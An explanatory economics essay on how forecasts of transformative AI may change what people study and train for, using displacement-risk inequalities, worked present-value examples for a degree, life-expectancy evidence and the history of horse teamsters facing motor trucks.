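# How expecting transformative AI changes what people study, train for and work at

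## Acting on a forecast and acting on a change that has happened

People choose degrees, retraining courses and jobs partly by what they expect employers to pay for in later years, and employers decide whom to train based on similar guesses. Now that AI systems write software and do a good deal of office work, those guesses have to include which work AI will do and when.

A student who begins a four-year degree in the autumn of 2026 first pays the fees and gives up four years of possible wages. The extra pay that has to make up for this arrives between about 2030 and 2070. Economists use the term human capital for skills and knowledge that raise a person's future earnings and take time and money to acquire, such as an accounting degree or the training behind a truck driver's licence. A person cannot sell human capital to someone else, as they might sell a house in a declining town. If employers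 stop paying for the student's skills in 2038, the student loses the extra pay for the remaining 32 years.

Workers and firms make similar bets over different periods. A 55-year-old worker deciding whether to stay, retrain or leave needs a forecast for perhaps the next ten years. A firm that pays to train a junior employee needs one for as long as it expects that employee to stay and be useful.

Transformative AI is the largest change that students, workers or firms might have to plan for. The term means AI that would change the economy at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. AI that did most paid work would qualify, but a program that let an accountant close the books in two days instead of five would not.

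Suppose a student decides against accounting because they believe AI will keep the books by 2035, even though firms still hire accountants at good pay. This is an anticipation effect, a change in behaviour caused by what people expect a technology to do. If the student decides against it because accounting firms have already cut jobs or pay, that is a reaction effect, a response to changes that have already happened. Motives often mix the two. A student who sees an older friend fail to find work and concludes that worse is coming is both reacting and anticipating. The distinction still matters because people can act on a wrong forecast and avoid an occupation that employers still need.

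### Why exposure is not risk

Many forecasts about AI and jobs start from AI exposure, the share of an occupation's or a course's tasks that AI could help with or do. If a job consists of ten equally long tasks and AI could help with or do six of them, the job's exposure is 60 per cent. Displacement risk, the chance that AI removes an occupation's jobs or cuts its pay, cannot be worked out from the exposure score.

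If AI takes over those six tasks completely, a worker spends four hours on a case that used to take ten, and can handle two and a half times as many cases. If customers want no more cases than before, the firm needs only 40 per cent of its staff. If the work becomes cheaper and customers want two and a half times as much of it, the firm needs all its staff. If they want four times as much, it needs 60 per cent more people. The exposure score is the same at every level of demand. It also counts tasks where AI only helps, for instance by producing a draft that somebody must check, which may save little time.

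A Carnegie Endowment report on the AI jobs debate sorts experts by when they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably and by how strong they think the forces that create new jobs are. An exposure score is relevant only to the first of these. Two economists could agree on every task AI will be able to do in 2035 and still disagree about whether the student should worry.

Sometimes the workers most exposed to a technology are also the most at risk from it. Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, a study of how American truck drivers respond to driverless vehicles, puts long-haul drivers among those most at risk, because their job has shrunk to little more than highway driving, which many developers want to automate. Local delivery drivers also do other work. For AI in general, it is much harder to tell who is at risk. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, a study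 of occupations under threat from new technology, saw signs that workers were already responding to the prospect of AI, but could not yet tell which workers AI endangers and which it may benefit.

People act on the risk they perceive, whatever the true risk. Salman therefore uses subjective displacement risk, a driver's own estimate, which can cover both whether and when machines will replace drivers. Two drivers with the same licence and employer can hold different estimates, so one may leave while the other signs up for another ten years.

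### How far the forecasts differ

A forecast about AI can go out of date well before a student finishes a degree. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon of leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure. Their update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. However, tenfold increases in the horizon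 are not all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the climb from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the climb from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful. Everyday work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the company data, at a success rate of 80 per cent.

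Expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ by more than a decade, partly because the experts are forecasting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sees a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expects full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. His fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, and means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated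 adult, measured by a battery of cognitive tests with a score from 0 to 100 per cent.

Other forecasters use milestones in the world of work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast covers one occupation in a handful of firms. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before it, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

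Legg gives his milestone an even chance of arriving by about the middle of the student's degree, while Erdil's median date would leave the student about ten years of work after graduation. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine may be able to do a task years before it is widely used. The first American to buy a commercial truck did so in 1897, but the country had only about 10,000 registered trucks in 1910.

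The gap is easier to judge when two people answer the same question. Patel asked Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the Lifland forecast, about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until it produces systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave it about a 20 per cent chance of happening before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 per cent. These estimates differ substantially, but a student who took either one seriously would have reason to consider it when making plans.

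Growth in output may be the closest of these measures to transformative AI as defined above. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives two earlier estimates of when the United States economy will grow by more than 5 per cent a year. Erdil's is 2055 to 2060, and that of Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at the research group Epoch AI, is 2035 to 2040. In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Erdil discussed a wait of some 30 years for AI to do everything that people can do remotely. The milestones are not identical, but Erdil's dates seem to have moved much closer.

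Recent experience gives some reason to favour the earlier forecast dates for AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders expected it to be a little faster. The student still can't tell from this when an accountant's pay will fall, because that depends on adoption and on demand for the work, which measures of AI's abilities leave out.

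### Three signs of anticipation

Employment records rarely show people's motives, but economists can look for patterns that expecting a fall in demand would produce and an actual fall would not. Teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons in American cities before motor trucks replaced them, are a useful example.

The clearest sign that people are acting on a forecast is that they move before the technology is in use. *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), NBER's summary of research by Cavounidis and colleagues, gives census counts of 421,983 teamsters in 1910, 350,657 in 1920 and 177,815 in 1930. The occupation therefore lost about a sixth of its workers in the 1910s, a decade that began with very few trucks, and about half of the rest in the 1920s. But Americans had over a million trucks by 1920, and a census taken every ten years is too infrequent to separate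 the teamsters who left in anticipation of trucks from those who left after trucks had affected their work.

Driverless vehicles allow a clearer test of whether people are acting on a forecast, because driverless trucks are not yet in wide use. Salman found that the share of licence holders with a commercial licence fell in Californian postal areas where companies ran driverless taxis, relative to other areas in the same county. The test is weaker for office work because many offices already use AI, so a drop in applicants could be a response to what AI has done or to what people think it will do next.

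Age is a second sign of whether people are acting on a forecast. If an occupation disappeared in 2035, a 20-year-old would lose most of a career and a 60-year-old very little, so the young should move more than the old. During the 1910s, entry into the teamsters' trade at age 30 fell by about a third from the decade before, and 30-year-olds also left at a higher rate, while more older workers joined than in the previous decade. Salman finds a similar pattern among New York drivers. With a one-standard-deviation increase in friendships with people in areas that had driverless taxis, the commercial licence share fell by 0.23 percentage points overall and by 0.41 points among the young.

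An ageing workforce does not show whether people are acting on a forecast, because occupations also age after demand has fallen, as young people stop entering and older workers stay where their skills still have some value. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore put more weight on older people who enter the threatened occupation. A 50-year-old would have little apparent reason to take up a trade after its market had collapsed, but could reasonably do so beforehand if the pay was good and they were likely to retire before machines took over the work.

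When people anticipate the end of an occupation, its wages rise while its employment falls, because new entrants want extra money for a job that may vanish. A fall in demand would lower both. Kevin Lang, one of the researchers who studied the teamsters, told the American public broadcaster GBH (2024), "The wages should be rising, and we should see the occupation getting older." Teamsters' pay in five cities rose between 1917 and 1919 relative to that of similarly paid workers, such as building labourers, and then fell sharply in the 1920s.

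Anything else that keeps workers out of an occupation can also raise its pay. American truck drivers' relative pay was near its peak in mid-2022, but the pandemic had disrupted trucking, and the NBER summary leaves open whether fear of automation contributed.

Firms' behaviour makes it even harder to tell from wages whether people are acting on a forecast or on a change that has happened. If employers expect AI to do junior work in three years and stop hiring trainees today, they are acting on a forecast, but they also reduce demand for labour, which puts downward pressure on pay and employment. Rising pay can be a sign that workers and students are anticipating AI, but falling pay may also reflect anticipation by employers.

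Anticipation also distorts estimates of how much damage a technology did. A researcher might compare an occupation just before the machines arrive with the same occupation afterwards. By the first date many workers have already left and pay has already risen, so the comparison understates the total loss of jobs and overstates the fall in wages. Cavounidis and colleagues point out both errors, and anyone who uses 2026 as the "before" year for AI makes them.

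This problem is unresolved in research on young workers. Their employment has declined in some occupations with high AI exposure. The obvious explanation is that employers want fewer of them, but Salman suggests that a sizeable part of the decline may come from young people avoiding work they expect AI to take. Starting pay would help distinguish the two explanations, since it should rise if young people are avoiding these jobs and fall if employers want fewer young workers.

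## How expected automation enters a decision to study or to change occupation

A truck driver who expects driverless trucks has to weigh good pay now against the chance that it will stop. Salman writes this choice as an inequality. A worker stays in occupation i, instead of moving to occupation j, if

wᵢ / (r + δ) ≥ wⱼ / r − c

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are yearly pay in the two occupations, r is the interest rate on safe savings, and c is the cost of switching, such as retraining fees and months without wages. Displacement risk, δ (delta), is a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that displacement happens, given that it has not happened yet.

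Both sides of the inequality are present values, meaning the sum today worth as much as the future pay. At 4 per cent interest, $1.5 million yields $60,000 a year for ever, so a secure job at $60,000 has a present value of $1.5 million. A 2 per cent chance each year that the pay stops for good lowers the job's present value as much as a rise in the interest rate from 4 to 6 per cent would.

Suppose the threatened occupation pays $80,000 a year, the alternative pays $60,000, and switching costs existing workers $200,000 but newcomers nothing. With no risk of displacement, the threatened occupation is worth $2 million to a newcomer and the alternative is worth $1.5 million. A displacement risk of about 1.3 per cent a year makes the two equal, so newcomers should avoid the threatened occupation if the risk is higher than that. Because existing workers must pay to switch, leaving makes sense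 for them only above about 2.2 per cent. If everyone puts the risk at 1.8 per cent, young people avoid the occupation while existing workers remain, so its workforce gets older.

These thresholds are surprisingly low. With a constant risk of 1.3 per cent a year, the job has an even chance of lasting 52 years, and few people would turn down a third more pay because of that risk. The thresholds are so low partly because workers in the formula live for ever, but mainly because those who lose the $80,000 job never earn anything again.

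The answer changes a great deal if workers can wait until they lose the first job, then pay the $200,000 and move to the $60,000 job. The newcomer should then take the risky job at any hazard below 10 per cent, because it pays $20,000 more every year until they have to switch. The existing worker has no reason to leave early at any hazard, because switching now costs as much as switching later and gives up the higher pay in between. Leaving early makes sense only if switching will become harder, for example because retraining may be harder at 55 than at 45, or because thousands of colleagues may apply for the same jobs in the same year. Salman's inequality describes the extreme case, in which a worker who waits too long cannot switch at all.

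### What a forecast does to the value of a degree

Consider a student who gives up $45,000 a year for four years, in fees and lost wages, and then earns $25,000 a year more than a non-graduate for the next 40 years. With continuous discounting at 3 per cent, the cost comes to about $170,000 and the extra pay is worth about $516,000. Now suppose that, from the first day of the course, AI has a fixed chance each year of permanently eliminating the extra pay.

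| Hazard per year | Median wait until the extra pay ends | Present value of the extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | $516,000 |
| 2% | 35 years | $354,000 |
| 5% | 14 years | $218,000 |
| 6.8% | 10 years | $170,000 |
| 10% | 7 years | $114,000 |

The degree breaks even at a hazard of about 6.8 per cent a year. Dividing 70 by the number of years until a forecast's median date gives the approximate hazard in per cent. Ege Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after it, which in 2026 implies a hazard of about 5 per cent. On that forecast, the degree still leaves the student ahead, but by about $48,000 instead of nearly $350,000.

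Shane Legg's estimate of an even chance of minimal AGI by 2028 implies a hazard of about 35 per cent a year. If graduates' extra pay ended when minimal AGI arrived, it would be worth only about $14,000 to a student starting now. But if employers adopted the technology slowly and graduates kept their extra pay for another ten years, it would be worth about $170,000 and the degree would roughly break even.

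The value of the extra pay also depends on how the risk is spread over time, which a median date doesn't show. If the student knew the extra pay would end in 2040, it would be worth about $192,000. With a constant hazard and the same median date, it is worth $218,000 because it might last for decades.

The most important assumption is that the extra pay disappears completely. If a third of it remained, that third alone would be worth about $172,000, and the degree would pay for itself however soon AI arrived. Two students who expect AI on the same date could therefore make different choices if one expects it to reduce graduates' extra pay and the other expects it to eliminate it.

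The starting figure of $25,000 is also a guess, which students often base on what graduates earn today. A firm that pays to train someone makes a similar calculation, but counts only the years it expects that person to stay.

### When AI threatens every occupation

Salman looks at one threatened occupation and holds the risk in all the others fixed, but notes that a new technology could raise the risk in several at once. In that case, δ can stand for how much riskier one occupation is than the rest. If transformative AI would do most paid work, any one occupation might carry little extra risk even when the total risk is large.

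If both jobs in the earlier example face the same hazard, the $80,000 job is worth more than the $60,000 job at every level of risk, because the hazard reduces both values by the same proportion. More generally, when fields take the same time and money to train for, a shared risk does not change their ranking. An accountant who expects AI to take over accounting and nursing in the same year would be no safer after retraining as a nurse.

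A risk common to all occupations weakens the case for spending years or large sums to enter any of them. Take a worker in a $60,000 job who could move to an $80,000 job at a cost of $200,000. With no AI risk, the extra $20,000 a year is worth $500,000 and the move is a good investment. At a common hazard of 6 per cent, the extra income is worth only $200,000, and at any higher hazard the move loses money. Expecting automation can therefore push people out of an occupation if they think only that one is in danger, but discourage them from moving if they think all occupations are.

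The length of training matters for the same reason. Suppose a two-year course also costs $45,000 a year but raises annual pay by only $14,000, for 42 years. Without risk, the four-year degree leaves the student about $120,000 better off than the short course does. At a hazard of 5 per cent, the short course leaves the student almost $9,000 better off than the degree does. A student could therefore respond to the same forecast by choosing a shorter course in the same field, which would not show up in a count of people leaving that field.

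Economists disagree about how evenly the risk is spread. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) ties it to whether a task's results are cheap to measure. In its model, pay for any task that becomes cheap to measure falls toward the cost of the computing power needed to do it, whatever education the job used to require. A junior analyst's market research is at high risk because somebody can check it almost at once, while an investor who takes responsibility for a decision whose results appear years later is safer. The paper advises people to use AI for intensive practice with quick feedback, to gain years of experience in months. That advice suits someone at high risk of automation, since training that takes months needs far less time to pay for itself.

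Wong (2026) argues in *The Skill Content of AI* that the recorded data AI learns from contains no first-personal experience, meaning what a person learns by living through something. In Wong's model, some tasks that need such experience stay with people however cheap computing becomes, and pay for the skill they require rises as AI gets cheaper. If Wong is right, the risk of automation differs between fields, and a student has good reason to choose among them. But the argument assumes that AI developers cannot find a substitute for that experience, which is hard to be sure of over a 40-year career.

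### Why a degree may still be worth it

The degree example assumes that the student must complete all four years, but real students can leave. If AI wiped out the value of the degree in the second year, they could drop out and avoid the fees and lost wages of the third and fourth. Allowing for this raises the break-even hazard from 6.8 to about 7.9 per cent. The increase is modest because most of the risk falls after graduation, when the student has already spent the money.

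Expected automation may make it more valuable to be able to change occupation after graduation. Jeff Strohl, the director of Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, argues that graduates learn to adapt their skills to unfamiliar fields, and that this has helped the bachelor's degree keep its value as jobs changed. An accounting graduate who moves into fraud investigation may keep much of the extra pay even if AI does the bookkeeping. In the example, general skills make it more likely that a third of the extra pay survives. They protect against the loss of one occupation much better than against the loss of most occupations, because the graduate needs another occupation to move into.

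Some fields of study make it easier to change occupation later. *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions* builds this difference into a model of students who look ahead when they choose a field. When the model simulates wide adoption of AI, total income responds more strongly than in models that ignore how new students change their choices. A student unsure which occupations AI will affect could reasonably accept lower starting pay for a field that leaves more occupations open.

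Employers also use degrees to judge applicants. A degree suggests that its holder can learn difficult material and finish what they start, which an employer may value even after the course content is out of date. This signal could become more valuable if junior jobs grow scarce and employers can be choosier. But it raises pay only while employers still hire people, and it would be less useful if employers could cheaply measure a worker's output directly.

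The $25,000 in the example is the gap between graduates' and non-graduates' pay, so it can also grow if non-graduates' pay falls. If automation cut non-graduates' pay by $10,000 a year from the start and left graduates' pay unchanged, the gap would be $35,000 and the break-even hazard would rise to about 9.5 per cent. A student who considers only the threat to graduate jobs might then reject a degree even though the alternative was getting worse.

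People also study for reasons other than pay. *Training for Obsolescence* (Peterson, 2025) cites research linking schooling to better health, more stable families and greater trust in others. At a hazard of 10 per cent, the degree in the example loses about $56,000, but a student willing to pay $15,000 a year for the experience of studying would still be better off enrolling.

### Whether people study less when they expect less time to benefit

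The calculation assumes that people invest less in education when they expect to benefit from it for fewer years. Researchers have tested this assumption on changes in how long people expect to live, but nobody can yet test it on transformative AI.

The maternal death rate in Sri Lanka fell by about 70 per cent between 1946 and 1953, from 1.8 to 0.5 deaths per 100 live births. Women had five children on average, so before the fall a girl had around a 9 per cent chance of eventually dying in childbirth. Free maternity care, ambulances and new drugs all contributed to the decline. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009), in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, asked whether girls then got more schooling. They compared how the schooling gap between girls and boys changed in districts with larger and smaller falls in maternal deaths. A new road or school that helped boys and girls equally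 would not affect this comparison.

The fall in maternal deaths in Sri Lanka added 1.5 years, or 4.1 per cent, to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before the age of 65. Girls' schooling rose by 0.17 years, or 4 per cent, and their literacy by one percentage point. A 10 per cent increase in life expectancy went with 6 to 10 per cent more education, an elasticity of 0.6 to 1.0. Deaths in childbirth suit this question well because they happen after the school years and do not affect schoolchildren's health. However, the researchers had no data on what families believed and had to assume that families noticed the change. Safer childbirth may also have affected how many children women planned to have, which could have altered the value of schooling for girls.

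Huntington disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, makes it possible to test the effect at a more individual level. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who started with the same risk and found that those who turned out to have the mutation completed less education and less job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, at the top of the Sri Lankan range.

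Huntington's disease may also affect education directly. Vazquez, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families*, studied 14,392 adults who had one parent with the disease. Those with a mutation certain to cause it had 16 per cent lower odds of finishing upper secondary school. But cognitive and psychiatric symptoms can appear one or two decades before problems with movement, so some carriers may have struggled at school because they were already ill. Participants whose parent first showed symptoms at 45 or later had more than twice the odds of finishing as those whose parent fell ill before 25, perhaps because fewer had to care for a sick parent as children. These associations do not separate the effect of a shorter time horizon from the effects of illness or family disruption. The Sri Lankan result is less open to this objection.

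Both settings resemble the common-risk case, because death ends a person's pay in every occupation. They are therefore better evidence about transformative AI than about a threat to one occupation, which workers can leave. But death also ends every other benefit of education, while graduates whose skills lose their market value keep the friendships, interests and perhaps better health they gained from studying. People may therefore cut their education less in response to AI than they would for an equal loss of years of life.

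The Sri Lankan data also cover a much smaller change. A hazard of 5 per cent reduces the expected number of years of extra pay by 65 per cent, from 40 to about 14, whereas Sri Lankan girls gained about 4 per cent. An elasticity of 1.0 would imply a collapse in college attendance if it held over such a large fall, but the Sri Lankan data cannot show whether it would hold.

People may not respond to a probability in proportion to its size. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, followed 1,001 people who had a parent or other close relative with Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined. Fewer than 10 per cent took it during the study, though it costs little and shows whether a person carries the mutation. After adjustment for age and sex, people who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to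 retire as those who knew they did not. Those who were uncertain retired at the same rate as people who knew they did not carry it. This was true even of uncertain people whose symptoms indicated at least a 90 per cent chance of having the disease.

The uncertain group also underestimated their risk. When examiners were more than 99 per cent sure that a participant was showing signs of the disease, participants put their own chance at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them said there was no chance. Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which hopeful beliefs make the years before an illness happier but lead to worse decisions.

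If people treat AI forecasts the same way, a student who reads that there is an even chance of full automation by 2040 might plan as if the chance were zero. The inequality and the degree example would then be a much better guide to what a careful student should do than to what most students do. The comparison is uncertain, though, because a student who takes AI seriously can choose another course, while someone at risk of Huntington disease cannot avoid it by planning. Facing the facts therefore has more practical benefit for the student. The fall in commercial licences near driverless taxis suggests that some workers do act on a threat even when nobody knows when it will arrive.

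### Studying or saving

Several recent models assume that everyone looks ahead. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), workers reconsider their occupation every period, with rational expectations about how automation and AI will change pay. Workers in such models start moving as soon as they expect a change. The Huntington results give some reason to think that real workers would move later.

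Peterson models the opposite case, in which nobody looks ahead. A school adopts AI because it makes certain skills easier to teach, and ignores that AI may also lower the pay for them. The school then spends too much of its students' time on those skills, and the mismatch grows as AI spreads. Programming may be an example, since AI tutors can help beginners learn to code while AI coding tools take over beginners' work.

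Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, then compared their ratings with a language model's ranking of how easily AI could replace each skill at work in the next five to ten years. Skills whose teaching was expected to improve more also tended to be ranked as easier to replace, with a correlation of 0.38 across 90 skills, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and one of the two rankings was an AI forecast. But it raises the possibility that a student who chooses courses based only on where teaching has improved most will end up with the skills most at risk.

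A person who expects human skills to lose their value could also put money into savings and shares instead of education. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this choice for households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. The model takes the probability of this happening in each year from forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. When it happens, the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI systems. In the main version, each household's share is proportional to its wealth at that moment. Each household therefore has a reason to save more than the others, but because they all do this, none gains a larger share by saving more, and all consume less in the meantime.

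The competition raises interest rates long before the technology exists. In Maresca's model, the one-year rate is about 10 per cent with Cotra's forecast and 16 per cent with the Metaculus forecast, compared with about 3 per cent when wealth does not affect who controls the AI. Households save around 80 per cent of output at first. Maresca calls this extreme and expects borrowing limits, habits and differences of opinion to moderate it. All households in the model have the same beliefs and starting wealth, so it does not cover the case where only a minority takes the forecasts seriously.

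An interest rate that high would change the student's decision even if the student had never heard of transformative AI. Discounted at 10 per cent, the four-year degree costs about $148,000 and its extra pay is worth about $165,000, before counting any risk of losing that pay. A 5 per cent annual risk of losing it cuts its value to about $91,000. Students who have to borrow at market rates would give up degrees because other people expected AI to end work.

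But it is not settled whether interest rates would rise or fall. In a later model by the same economist, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while economic growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year. According to the financial news site Blockworks, this happens because people who live on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets save much more. At an interest rate of zero and a hazard of 5 per cent, the degree would cost $180,000 and bring in about $354,000.

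That figure overstates the degree's value because it uses the safe interest rate, which is too low for extra pay that might vanish just when the student needs it most. If AI took over most work, the extra pay would stop along with other wages. Shares in AI companies could instead rise in value in that case and fall if AI disappointed. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an economy in which AI suddenly raises total output but reduces the fraction that goes to ordinary households. These households cannot buy into private AI businesses, so they pay high prices for publicly traded AI shares as partial insurance. A student with $170,000 who fears transformative AI might want some of the same insurance. Few students have that choice, however, because much of the $170,000 is wages they have yet to earn, and a lender who will finance a degree is unlikely to lend an 18-year-old the same sum to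 buy shares.

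## Why pay rises in an occupation that people expect to disappear

A student or truck driver considering an occupation takes its pay as given. But if thousands of young people avoid the same occupation, employers who still need the work done have to offer more, which draws some of them back. Cavounidis and colleagues modeled where this process settles, then looked for its effects among teamsters and in other occupations.

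### Pay and numbers before and after the machine

Economists call this an overlapping-generations model, because in every period one generation is starting work while another is finishing. Everybody works for two periods, such as ages 20 to 40 and 40 to 60. People choose an occupation when they are young and, in the simplest version, keep it for life. An occupation pays less when more people work in it.

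The occupation can be in one of three stages. In the no-shock stage, everyone expects demand for the work to last. In anticipatory dread, people know that demand could fall for good, with a hazard rate of λ (lambda) per period, but it has not fallen yet. In the aftermath, demand has fallen and nobody expects it to change again. At every stage, a young person enters the occupation if

(wₜ − ϑ) + δ(E[wₜ₊₁] − ϑ) > 0

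Here wₜ is pay now and E[wₜ₊₁] is the pay the person expects in the second half of their career. Theta (ϑ) is the lowest pay at which they would choose this work over their best alternative, and it differs from person to person. The discount factor δ is a number below 1 that makes later pay count for less. It is not the displacement risk δ in Salman's inequality. Dread lowers E[wₜ₊₁] because there is now a probability λ that the second half of the career will pay much less.

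Suppose a trade has 1,000 workers, half of them young, and pays $50,000 a year. For every $3,000 rise in pay, employers want 40 fewer workers. Each extra $1,000 of average pay over a career attracts 20 more recruits per generation. The example ignores interest. People then learn of a machine that has a two-in-three chance of arriving in any 20-year period, or a little over 5 per cent a year. When it arrives, employers will want 800 fewer workers at any rate of pay.

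| Stage | Workers | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| Anticipatory dread, once numbers settle | 880 | $59,000 |
| The period in which the machine arrives | 560 | $23,000 |
| Aftermath, once numbers settle | 400 | $35,000 |

Pay rises while people fear the machine because fewer young people are willing to join at the old rate. The extra $9,000 is the obsolescence rent, the additional pay an occupation must offer when people fear it will disappear. It only partly makes up for the threat. A new recruit earns $59,000 in the first half of their career. In the second half, they have a one-in-three chance of earning $59,000 and a two-in-three chance of earning $23,000, which averages $35,000. Their expected pay over the whole career is therefore $47,000, which is $3,000 less than before anyone had heard of the machine, so the trade attracts 440 young people per generation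 instead of 500.

When the machine arrives, pay drops below its long-run level. The 440 people who joined during the dread are now in the second half of their careers and cannot leave. Only 120 young people join them, but the total of 560 is still 160 more than the occupation can support in the long run. Pay recovers once the older workers have retired.

To explain why older people might enter, Cavounidis and colleagues let some workers change occupation at the start of the second period, after they have seen whether the machine has arrived. Someone who would do the work for $55,000 a year turns it down at 20, because it pays only $47,000 on average over a career. If the machine hasn't arrived by the time they are 40, they can take the job at $59,000 and retire before the next period begins. This assumes that too few people can switch to affect pay much.

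If enough people can switch at 40, the trade may end up with more older workers than it had before the threat. But if everyone can switch, the extra pay disappears, because nobody risks getting stuck. The extra pay should therefore be larger in an occupation that takes years to train for and is hard to leave than in one that people can join or leave within a month.

### Teamsters before and after the motor truck

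Thomas Edison said in 1895 that it was "only a question of time" before motors drove the trucks in every large city. Cavounidis and colleagues date the teamsters' dread to about 1910–1919, when it was becoming clear that trucks would replace horses but was still unclear how soon.

| Year | Registered motor trucks | Teamsters | Share of employed men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | very few | 407,747 | 1.75% |
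| 1910 | about 10,000 | 421,983 | 1.38% |
| 1920 | just over 1 million | 350,657 | 1.07% |
| 1930 | about 3.5 million (1929) | 177,815 | 0.47% |

In the 1910s, a business owner still had good reasons to keep horses. A 1913 article in *Scientific American* calculated that horses could haul a load further for a dollar than a petrol truck of the same size, though not as far as an electric one. Trucks also needed better roads, which depended on local governments. There were only 250,000 trucks in 1916. Trucks then proved useful in the First World War, and afterwards the army sold many of them to civilians. Registrations rose by almost 300,000 between 1918 and 1919.

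The fall in the number of teamsters in the 1910s is weak evidence of dread. Teamsters' share of employed men fell by a little over a fifth in that decade, but it had fallen by about as much in the 1900s, when there were hardly any trucks. The size of the fall also depends on who counts as a teamster. In an official count published in 1943, which left out men who made deliveries for shops, the number of teamsters fell by only 5 per cent in the 1910s, compared with 17 per cent in the table.

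Demand collapsed earlier in other horse trades because cars spread before trucks. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of stable workers fell from 63,000 to 19,000 and the number of carriage drivers from 35,000 to 10,000. Teamsters did not suffer losses on that scale until the 1920s.

The ages of the men who joined and left are better evidence. Cavounidis and colleagues linked individual men's records across censuses. For each age, they calculated what share of men in other jobs became teamsters between 1910 and 1920 and what share of teamsters stayed, then compared both with the rates for 1900 to 1910. Entry fell by about a third among the young and rose among older men. The rate of staying also fell among the young, to about 80 per cent of its earlier level for men who were 20 in 1910, and rose among the oldest men. In the 1920s, after demand had collapsed, both rates were below their 1900s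 levels at every age.

Older men's entry into general labouring, the occupation that supplied the most new teamsters, also held up somewhat better than younger men's in the 1910s, but the difference was much smaller than for teamsters. This makes it less likely that the pattern among teamsters came from a general change in older men's willingness to take up this kind of work, caused by the war for example. Contrary to the model, the rate of staying fell with age over a small range among the very youngest teamsters.

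The evidence on pay broadly fits the model. It comes from union pay scales for drivers of two-horse wagons in Boston, Chicago, New York, St Louis and San Francisco. Relative to pay in similar trades, the drivers' pay was an estimated 8.1 per cent higher by 1919 than in 1913 to 1916. It then fell by 19.8 per cent in a single year and stayed below its earlier level through 1931.

But the increase was only marginally statistically significant, and there are no pay figures for 1901 to 1912, so nobody can check whether pay began to rise when the threat first appeared. The war could also have raised pay by creating more goods to haul. However, the tonnage carried by rail was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919, which does not suggest a boom in haulage.

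A wartime shortage of unskilled men is harder to rule out. Teamsters' pay follows the predicted pattern when compared individually with pay in most of the similar trades, but not with building labourers' pay. A shortage could explain this exception, because it would have raised pay in both occupations.

Once trucks had taken over, former teamsters' next jobs depended heavily on their age. Of those who left the trade in the 1920s, 13 per cent of the men aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5 per cent of those aged 56 to 65. The older men more often became labourers (25 per cent, against 15 per cent of the younger group) or farmers (19 per cent, against 9 per cent).

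Cavounidis and colleagues give two reasons for this difference. Older workers have fewer years left to benefit from learning something new, and they lose more by giving up skills they have spent decades building. Experience as a teamster did help with the new driving jobs, since the men knew the streets and how to load a wagon. Fewer than 6 per cent of younger men who left labouring in the 1920s became truck or tractor drivers, a smaller share than among the young teamsters who left. But almost nine in ten of those teamsters still did something else.

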